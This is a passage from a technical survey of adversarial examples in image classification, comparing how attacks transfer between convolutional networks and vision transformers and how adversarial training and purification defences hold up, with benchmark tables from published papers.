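Alignment does not explain why networks with different layers should have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. In their terms, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training leads a classifier to use any useful feature, so classifiers trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature can then fool all of them.

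Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Perturb each training image until an ordinary classifier assigns it to a wrong class t.
2. Relabel the image as t, so that the training set looks mislabelled to a person.
3. Train a new classifier on these images and labels.
4. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the new classifier was 63.3% accurate when the target class t was random and 43.7% accurate when every class had its own fixed wrong label. With fixed wrong labels, a classifier that relied on the visible content of the training images would give wrong answers, so the new classifier must have learned something useful from the perturbations. This is good causal evidence that perturbations contain real features of the target class.

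The evidence about transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make a dataset of this kind, then trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This is only a correlation, and any general resemblance to ResNet-50 could produce it. The researchers also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

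Shared training data alone can't explain why an attack transfers better to some architectures than to others. The benchmark's classifiers all learned to label ImageNet photographs, so if shared data were the full explanation, an attack should transfer about equally well to each of them. The explanation also has to cover which features each architecture learns.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared features more directly. They perturbed one image to make ResNet-50's second-to-last layer respond to it as to an unrelated image. They then measured how similarly another network responded to the two images. The cosine similarity was 0.67 in DenseNet-121, 0.33 in VGG-16 and 0.07 in ViT.

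This fits the idea that ResNet-50 shares fewer features with ViT, but the similarity figures for different networks aren't on a common scale. The similarity was 0.53 in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, yet only 0.4% of targeted attacks from the same surrogate succeeded on CLIP.

In Cox and Bunzel's geometric description, each classifier has a region of adversarial examples around an image, and an attack transfers between two classifiers if it lands where their regions overlap. They cite a 2017 estimate that these regions extend in about 25 independent directions, which makes some overlap likely. The description also implies more transfer between similar networks, but it doesn't identify which architectural differences separate the regions.

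### The path of the gradient

A ResNet block outputs z + F(z), so its derivative is 1 + F′(z). Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives together. For three blocks, the product is

(1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′)(1 + F₃′)

Multiplied out, this product has eight terms, one for each route the gradient can take. The term 1 corresponds to the route that uses only the skip connections, and F₁′F₂′F₃′ to the route through the layers of every block.

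The skip gradient method (SGM), from *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), multiplies each F′ by a decay factor below 1. A factor of 0.5 reduces the weight of the route through all three blocks to an eighth, while the route through only the skip connections is unchanged. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends the method to a wider class of skip connections.

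ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, normally blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) passes the gradient through as if ReLU were absent. A later method, BPA, instead gives ReLU and max pooling smoother derivatives.

Wang and colleagues tested all three on ResNet-50.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
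| Momentum FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| With SGM | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 33.5% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| With LinBP | 87.7% | 47.5% | 18.9% | 22.7% | 44.0% | 37.2% |
| With BPA | 96.9% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 50.2% | 75.1% | 65.3% |

Every row uses the same surrogate with the same weights, so the gains come from the altered backward pass. This is causal evidence, unlike the correlation between alignment and transfer.

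On VGG-16, SGM adds 15 points to the success rate and LinBP adds 30, but on ViT each adds only 4. Part of that gap could arise because the same improvement in an attack changes fewer labels when most images are far from being misclassified. Comparing the odds of success reduces this problem. SGM doubles the odds on VGG-16 and LinBP multiplies them by five, while on ViT each multiplies them by only 1.4. So both methods seem to help more against VGG-16.

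The reason may be that SGM and LinBP remove parts of the gradient specific to ResNet-50 and leave patterns that other convolutional networks also use. But the gains are also modest on Inception-v3, which is convolutional, so a simple split between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't fit the results well. Shared skip connections can't be the reason, because VGG-16 has none and ViT has many.

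BPA reaches 41.4% on ViT with the same convolutional surrogate, which is also evidence against a fixed barrier between the two families. ResNet-50 therefore contained information useful for fooling ViT that the ordinary gradient had obscured.

### Patches and attention

Transformers offer other routes for the gradient. In a self-attention layer, the output for patch i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector of patch j and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. A change to the image affects this output through both the values and the weights. If the attention weights are specific to one transformer, an attack that exploits them should transfer badly, and ignoring that route should help.

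PNAPA makes this change by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. It also leaves randomly chosen patches out of the perturbation. TGR works on individual tokens, the vectors that represent patches inside the network. It scales down their gradients and masks the most extreme ones. ATT adjusts the size of the gradient in each layer to reduce its variance, and weakens the part of the gradient that comes from attention. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results with ViT as the surrogate.

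| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | PiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNAPA | 47.3% | 69.3% | 95.3% | 55.8% | 64.2% |
| TGR | 57.9% | 80.3% | 99.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| ATT | 61.1% | 79.7% | 100.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |

ATT beats PNAPA by 17 points on Swin and by 14 on ResNet-50, which has no tokens or attention. So ATT's advantage doesn't depend on the victim sharing those components with the surrogate. As with BPA, the more likely cause is that its gradient is less specific to the surrogate.

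ATA instead targets the surrogate's attention and its most sensitive patch vectors. It nearly always fooled ViT but rarely fooled Swin. This fits the idea that attention ties an attack to one transformer, but the methods also differ in several other ways. The benchmark doesn't include a plain momentum attack built on ViT, so it doesn't measure how much any of these methods gained by altering tokens or attention.

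### Sharp maxima

An attack can also overfit to the surrogate by climbing a narrow peak in its loss. Suppose the victim's loss has a peak of the same shape, shifted by a distance d. At the surrogate's peak, the victim's loss is then about

½·h·d²

below its own maximum, where h is the curvature. A peak with a tenth of the curvature has a tenth of the shortfall. The explanation predicts that attacks which look for broad, flat peaks will transfer better, even if they do no better on the surrogate.

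RAP looks for flat peaks by maximising the worst loss nearby:

max over x′ of [min over small n of L(x′ + n, y)]

GNP penalises a large gradient, PGN approximates the curvature, and MEF solves a problem like RAP's using samples near the image. GRA, included for comparison, averages gradients from nearby points without an explicit term for flatness. Wang and colleagues ran all of them on ResNet-50.

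| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GNP | 100.0% | 68.9% | 16.9% | 36.4% |
| RAP | 99.9% | 87.8% | 23.8% | 53.7% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 88.7% | 50.1% | 73.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

MEF raises the attack success rate on ViT by 54 points while doing slightly worse on the surrogate, which is consistent with the explanation. But GNP and RAP, which are also designed to find flat peaks, add only 2 and 9 points on ViT, where GRA does much better than either.

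Flatness could still explain GRA's success. The average of the gradients around an image is the gradient of the average loss there, and that average loss is high only on a broad peak. An attack that averages gradients may therefore find flat regions without being designed to. The benchmark shows that these changes to the search improve transfer, but not why, because it doesn't measure how flat the loss is around the images each attack produces.

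### Slightly robust surrogates

An attacker can also train the surrogate to resist small perturbations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) used this idea for targeted attacks, and Springer and colleagues then tested it extensively. They attacked 1,000 images using ResNet-50 classifiers trained on adversarial examples with different L2 budgets, running 300 steps per image with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates.

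| Surrogate's training budget (L2) | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, allows a change of only about 0.07 per value on the 0 to 255 scale. Training against changes this small still raised success on ViT more than eightfold, even though the surrogate's architecture stayed the same.

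Attacks become weaker again when the surrogate is too robust. Convolutional victims were easiest to fool with a surrogate trained at a budget of about 0.1, while the best training budget for transformers was higher. The similarity between features also rose and then fell. For ViT, it was 0.07 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.21 at a training budget of 0.5, and 0.09 at a budget of 5.

Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use the fragile features that ordinary victims use. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for the same rise and fall. They found that training against small perturbations quickly made the surrogate smoother and only slightly reduced its alignment with victims. Training against larger perturbations barely improved smoothness but kept reducing alignment. The two explanations are compatible, since not using the victim's features would also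 reduce alignment.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested robust surrogates from more than one family. They adversarially trained 36 architectures at a budget of 2/255 and paired each with an ordinary version. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet-v2 and ViT-Tiny) as surrogates and both versions of eight larger ones as victims. They ran the MIG attack at 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images. MIG is a momentum method that adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the input.

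| Surrogates | Victims | Victims' accuracy, no attack | Victims' accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary victims by only 6 points more than ordinary surrogates did, but their advantage against robust victims was 35 points. Robust surrogates took about 51 points off the accuracy of robust victims and 52 off that of ordinary ones, so the 13.2% in the table reflects the robust victims' lower starting accuracy rather than a stronger attack.

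Transfer also differs between close and distant pairs, which the average doesn't show. The table below gives the accuracy of ordinary victim models under attack, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogate and victim | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 | 14.4% | 22.9% |
| ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base | 33.9% | 39.5% |
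| DenseNet-121 to ViT-Base | 53.1% | 34.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 to ViT-Base | 43.9% | 29.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 to ViT-Base | 60.4% | 40.0% |

Robust training weakened transfer within these three families and strengthened it from convolutional networks to ViT-Base. We would expect this if robust training removes features specific to one family and leaves more widely shared ones. Awad and colleagues support a similar explanation with maps of the pixels that most influence each classifier, though a few such maps are suggestive at best. Their robust DenseNet-121 relies on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relies more on feathers and background.

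Awad and colleagues used existing weights for the ordinary classifiers but trained the robust convolutional ones themselves, without extra data augmentation. The CutMix result shows that augmentation can make a surrogate much worse, so part of the robust surrogates' advantage may come from training without it.

### Fine-tuning towards the data distribution

The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) retrains the surrogate for a different purpose. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) argues that an untargeted attack transfers well if it moves an image away from where images of its class normally lie, and that a targeted attack should move it towards the target class's distribution. Victim models with different architectures have learned from roughly the same data distribution, so they should all respond to such a move.

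An ordinary surrogate's gradient need not point that way. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to keep classifying images correctly while bringing two gradients closer together:

- the gradient of the log density implied by the surrogate for the image's class
- the gradient of the log density of real images in that class

The attacker then runs an ordinary gradient attack on the fine-tuned surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DRA fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of images, Swin on 86.4% and ViT on 75.3%. The ViT rate is 61 percentage points higher than momentum FGSM achieved with the original ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Success against the original ResNet-50 fell slightly, to 94.3%, because the attack no longer used that network's gradients.

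DRA is strong evidence that a convolutional surrogate can produce attacks that work well on transformers. The fine-tuning caused the improvement, but it may have done so partly by making the surrogate smoother, as well as by matching the data distribution. Smoothness also helped in the experiments on Jacobian penalties. OPS attacks built on ResNet-50 did even better against ViT without any retraining of the surrogate, so changing the weights is only one way to get a more transferable gradient.

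### Evidence from trained generators

The experiments above on alignment, shared features, gradient paths, attention, flatness and robust surrogates all used per-image attacks. The alignment formula extends to a generator G, whose perturbations raise the victim's average loss, to first order, by the mean of G(x)·g(x) over all images x. A generator uses the same weights for every image, so it should mostly learn changes that raise the surrogate's loss on many images and miss narrow peaks in the loss around single images.

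If per-image attacks transfer poorly because of narrow peaks, a generator should transfer better than a per-image search that uses the same loss and surrogate. Nakka and Salzmann's feature-based generator outperformed ten-step PGD with the same loss. This supports the overfitting explanation, though ten steps of plain PGD is a weak baseline.

A generator can still overfit to the surrogate's weights, as Baluja and Fischer's did on digits until they trained it against several classifiers. M3D's changing surrogates may help in the same way, but M3D also uses a different loss from TTP, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogates.

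In the ablation by Wu and colleagues, the most controlled of these generator tests, features learned without labels transferred better than features learned with labels. All of the surrogates were vision transformers, so the gain came from what the surrogate had learned, not from a change in the type of architecture.

An attacker could fairly easily use several of the per-image methods when training a generator. The generator's training gradient passes through the surrogate, where SGM or LinBP could alter it, and a slightly robust or DRA-tuned classifier could serve as the surrogate. None of the seven generative attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses these methods, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much they would improve a generator.

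## Victim classifiers trained to resist attack

Most of the victim classifiers discussed so far had ordinary training, and attackers could often fool them with adversarial images made using other networks. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in a classifier's training, changes these results a great deal. It also makes architectures harder to compare, because the most robust classifiers differ in training data and methods as well as architecture.

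### A min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss on unaltered images small. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* replaces each image's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over w of the average over images of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)]

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. In practice, each training step goes as follows:

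1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss, then discard the altered images.

For CIFAR-10, the paper used seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. Each update therefore takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

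If the classifier is linear, the attacker can lower its score w·x + b by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Adversarial training adjusts the weights to keep the score above zero even after subtracting that amount. It can do this by raising the score or by shrinking weights that contribute little to it. In the earlier four-pixel example, the score was 0.35 and the attacker could remove 0.4, so adversarial training would keep adjusting the weights even though the classifier already labels the unaltered image correctly.

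Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring that change if the loss is smooth and PGD finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

The attack used during training has to be reasonably strong. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on single-step FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

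### Capacity

The 2017 paper also found that robust classification needs a bigger network. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small squares around each point. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend more.

The researchers tested the effect of network size on MNIST. They started with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. As the networks grew, the loss under attack fell. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width reached 87.3% accuracy without an attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

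These experiments varied the size of one kind of network, so they provide evidence about capacity but little about whether convolutions or attention are better for robustness.

### Size, data and method on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, RobustBench listed a WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy without an attack. A WideResNet is a ResNet with extra filters in each layer, and this one has 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. The 2017 paper's network had 44.04% robust accuracy on the same test, almost 30 points lower.

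Much of that rise didn't require a new architecture. The 2017 entry is a WideResNet-34-10, and later training methods brought the same design to 58.04% without extra images and 60.27% with 10 million synthetic ones. Training data can matter just as much. In one 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% without additional images and 65.87% with them.

Comparing networks from the same paper helps to measure the effect of network size. Two 2021 papers each describe several networks trained with synthetic images, 1 million in one paper and 100 million in the other. The table gives each network's robust accuracy.

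| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58% | not listed |

The number of weights in a WideResNet grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so the 70-16 network has more than six times as many as the 28-10. Its robust accuracy was about three points higher, and adding another 36 layers raised it by a further 0.4 points.

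The leading entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which fitted formulas for how robust accuracy grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Both of its listed networks used 300 million synthetic images. The smaller, a WideResNet-82-8, scored 71.59%. A 2023 WideResNet-70-16 scored slightly less, 70.69%, with over three times as many weights but only 50 million synthetic images. Enlarging a network without adding data is therefore an inefficient way to gain robustness.

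The study predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation is used in training. It estimates a similar limit for people, because some perturbations within the 8/255 budget change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. If that is right, perfect accuracy under this budget isn't a sensible goal.

### Vision transformers on small images

WideResNets dominate the CIFAR-10 list, and the best transformer on it, an XCiT-L12, scores only 57.58%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 first at 42.66% and the best transformer at 35.08%. These results do not necessarily mean that transformers are poor at resisting attacks on small images.

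Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, give good reason to doubt this. They trained standard vision transformers with 2×2 patches, using 50 million images from a diffusion model. Under AutoAttack, their largest model, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are higher than those of the leaders on the two lists, although neither list includes ViT-L/2.

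Their ablations show how much of this came from training:

- **Data.** With only the original CIFAR-10 images, the smaller ViT-B/2 kept 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With synthetic images making up 90% of the mix, it kept 73.8%.
- **Optimiser.** WideResNets usually train with stochastic gradient descent. With that method, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% accuracy even without an attack. Switching to an optimiser called Lion raised this to 94.4%, with 71.3% robust accuracy. The same switch gave a WideResNet-28-10 about 0.1 points of robust accuracy.
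- **Length of training.** ViT-L/2 scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and 74.97% after 10,000.

After 2,000 epochs each, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% and the WideResNet-70-16 scored 70.69%. The transformer has about a third as many parameters, so it seems more efficient, but it is only 0.62 percentage points more robust. The comparison doesn't include a large WideResNet trained for 10,000 epochs, so the 74.97% reached with that much training doesn't show which architecture is better.

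Comparing architectures using only the optimiser and data settings that suit a WideResNet would have made the transformer look very weak. This effect probably explains some of the earlier results, though it doesn't mean every architecture would reach the same score with the right training.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, where robustness tests usually allow perturbations of up to 4/255, the order is different. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) names Swin-L, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, as large models that do well there. The same paper reports that training at a much larger scale gives about 71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Before MeanSparse appeared in June 2024, the best figure on RobustBench's ImageNet list was 59.56%.

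Singh, Croce and Hein had earlier set records with adversarially trained ConvNeXts and vision transformers, beating previous results for ResNet-50, WideResNet, Swin and XCiT. A standard vision transformer first cuts the image into patches in a single step, and they replaced that step with several small convolutions. This improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training.

Convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt-L also do well on ImageNet, so robustness there does not require self-attention. Transformers may do better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 partly because ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. This explanation would fit with how much synthetic data helped ViT-B/2.

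### AdvGAN against a robust digit classifier

The 2017 paper's adversarially trained MNIST network was released as a public challenge, with attacks limited to an L-infinity budget of 0.3. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* reports AdvGAN's results against it. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left |
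|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradients | 95.23% |
| PGD | gradients | 93.66% |
| Optimisation, one image at a time | gradients | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | gradients in training only | 88.93% |
| AdvGAN | black-box | 92.76% |

The network misclassified about one digit in nine when AdvGAN was trained using the network's gradients, and about one in fourteen when it was trained without them. Both rates are low for a method that succeeds on almost every image against an undefended classifier.

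The generator's lead over PGD is also smaller than it looks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports 93.2% accuracy under one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. If AdvGAN was tested on the same network, its advantage over the 20-run attack was about 0.4 percentage points. It is still impressive that a generator could match 20 runs of PGD with one forward pass.

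A generator trained against an ordinary classifier succeeds much less often against a robust one. AdvGAN's images fooled an undefended Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 99.3% of the time, but the rate fell to 14.3% when the network was adversarially trained with FGSM and 20.8% when it was trained with a multi-step attack. These rates are only weak evidence that FGSM training is the better defence, because the attack never used the defended networks' gradients, and an attacker who did might get very different results. Multi-step training also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images more, which could raise its rate if the count includes images the classifier would have got wrong without an attack.

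The 2017 paper found the same protection against transferred PGD. Its CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate without an attack and 86.0% accurate on images built against a normally trained copy. Accuracy fell to 64.2% on images built against another adversarially trained copy, which is consistent with the advantage that Awad and colleagues found for robust surrogates.

### Longer training and smoothing

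*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* found that the same change to a generator can strengthen attacks on one kind of victim and weaken them on another. Its generators were trained against an ordinary Inception-v3. The victims included two versions of Inception ResNet v2 with almost the same architecture but different training. One was trained normally, and the other was also trained on FGSM examples, some of them generated using other networks.

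The table gives success rates on 1,000 images at a budget of 16. "Smoothed" means a 3×3 Gaussian filter averaged each pixel with its neighbours before the step that enforces the budget.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Best per-image attack | 69.2% | 37.4% |
| Generator, paintings | 99.8% | 64.8% |
| Generator, paintings, smoothed | 97.6% | 75.9% |
| Generator, ImageNet | 97.5% | 36.4% |
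| Generator, ImageNet, smoothed | 90.5% | 68.9% |

Smoothing weakened the ImageNet generator's attack by 7 points against the ordinary version and strengthened it by 32.5 points against the robust one. Larger filters weakened the attack on both versions because they blurred away too much of the pattern. The paper also reports a gain for the generator trained on comics, but its three smoothed results on robust victims are identical to those of a different attack, which suggests a copying error.

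Longer training had the opposite effect from smoothing. As training went on, the generator's images became steadily better at fooling the ordinary version of the classifier and worse at fooling the robust one. The researchers therefore trained the generator for ten epochs to attack ordinary classifiers and stopped early to attack robust ones. To know when to stop, an attacker needs some robust classifier to test the images on.

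Naseer and colleagues' explanation is that the two kinds of classifier rely on different features. A generator that trains long enough against an ordinary classifier converges on the kind of perturbation that the robust victim was trained on. The generators' patterns were smooth early in training and became locally strong later, which supports a more specific version of this explanation. Stopping early and filtering the output may both work because they remove fine detail that the robust victim has learned to ignore.

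The high success rates in the table call for some caution because these victims were trained on single-step examples. For a separate set of 5,000 images, the paper reports the increase in error rather than the success rate. At a budget of 16, the paintings generator raised the error of the robust Inception ResNet v2 by 33.2 points without smoothing and 42.9 with it. At a budget of 32, the increases were 69.7 and 73.3 points, so smoothing made less difference at the larger budget.

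### Ordinary errors in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes one adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, which was made with a fast method from 2020. The table compares it with VGG-16. ADA is a generator that also tries to shift the classifier's attention. The other attacks appeared in earlier comparisons.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
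| Iterative FGSM | 36.5% | 39.7% |
| ADA (generator) | 89.4% | 38.4% |
| LTP (generator) | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| CDTP (generator) | 99.2% | 42.1% |
| dSVA (generator) | 90.3% | 42.5% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 60.9% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 70.8% |

Almost every attack, including iterative FGSM, has a success rate near 40%, so a rate at that level is not impressive. These rates include images that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, but the lowest success rates suggest that it mislabels roughly 38% to 40% of them.

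If so, the generators barely affected the classifier. LTP's 41.1% would mean that it changed the classifier's answer from right to wrong on perhaps one to three images in a hundred, although it fooled VGG-16 almost every time. OPS and DRA had a larger effect. OPS fooled the classifier on about a third of the images it would otherwise have got right, and DRA on about half.

The targeted results largely avoid this problem. The three targeted generators succeeded on 0.1% to 0.2% of images. M3D, the strongest of them, reached 88.5% on ResNet-50 and 0.2% here. Targeted attacks can succeed at this budget, since targeted OPS reached 45.2%.

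The classifier may still not be robust at 16/255, which is four times the usual test budget on ImageNet. The attacks all came from other networks, and an attacker with the classifier's own weights would probably do far better. An obvious missing experiment is to train LTP or M3D against a robust surrogate and run the same test.

### Purification

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image first. HGD and NRP use networks trained to remove perturbations. DiffPure adds random noise to mask much of the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues tested all three, and the table gives untargeted success rates.

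| Attack | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| ADA | 1.4% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| LTP | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 73.5% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| dSVA | 72.7% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| OPS | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

A purifier's measured effectiveness depends heavily on the attack. HGD stops ADA almost completely but does almost nothing against LTP. The ranking of attacks also changes with the defence: among these generators, dSVA is the weakest against NRP and the strongest against DiffPure. OPS succeeds on 89% of images defended by DiffPure, although DiffPure appears almost fully effective when tested only with iterative FGSM.

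These attacks also didn't account for the purifier. An attacker who knows about it could include it when computing gradients, or train a generator through it, which requires running the purifier at every training step. Random noise makes those gradients unreliable, which is a form of gradient masking. Partly for this reason, RobustBench accepts only defences without randomness or an optimisation loop, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. DiffPure therefore doesn't qualify, so its scores can't appear beside those of the adversarially trained classifiers on the leaderboard.
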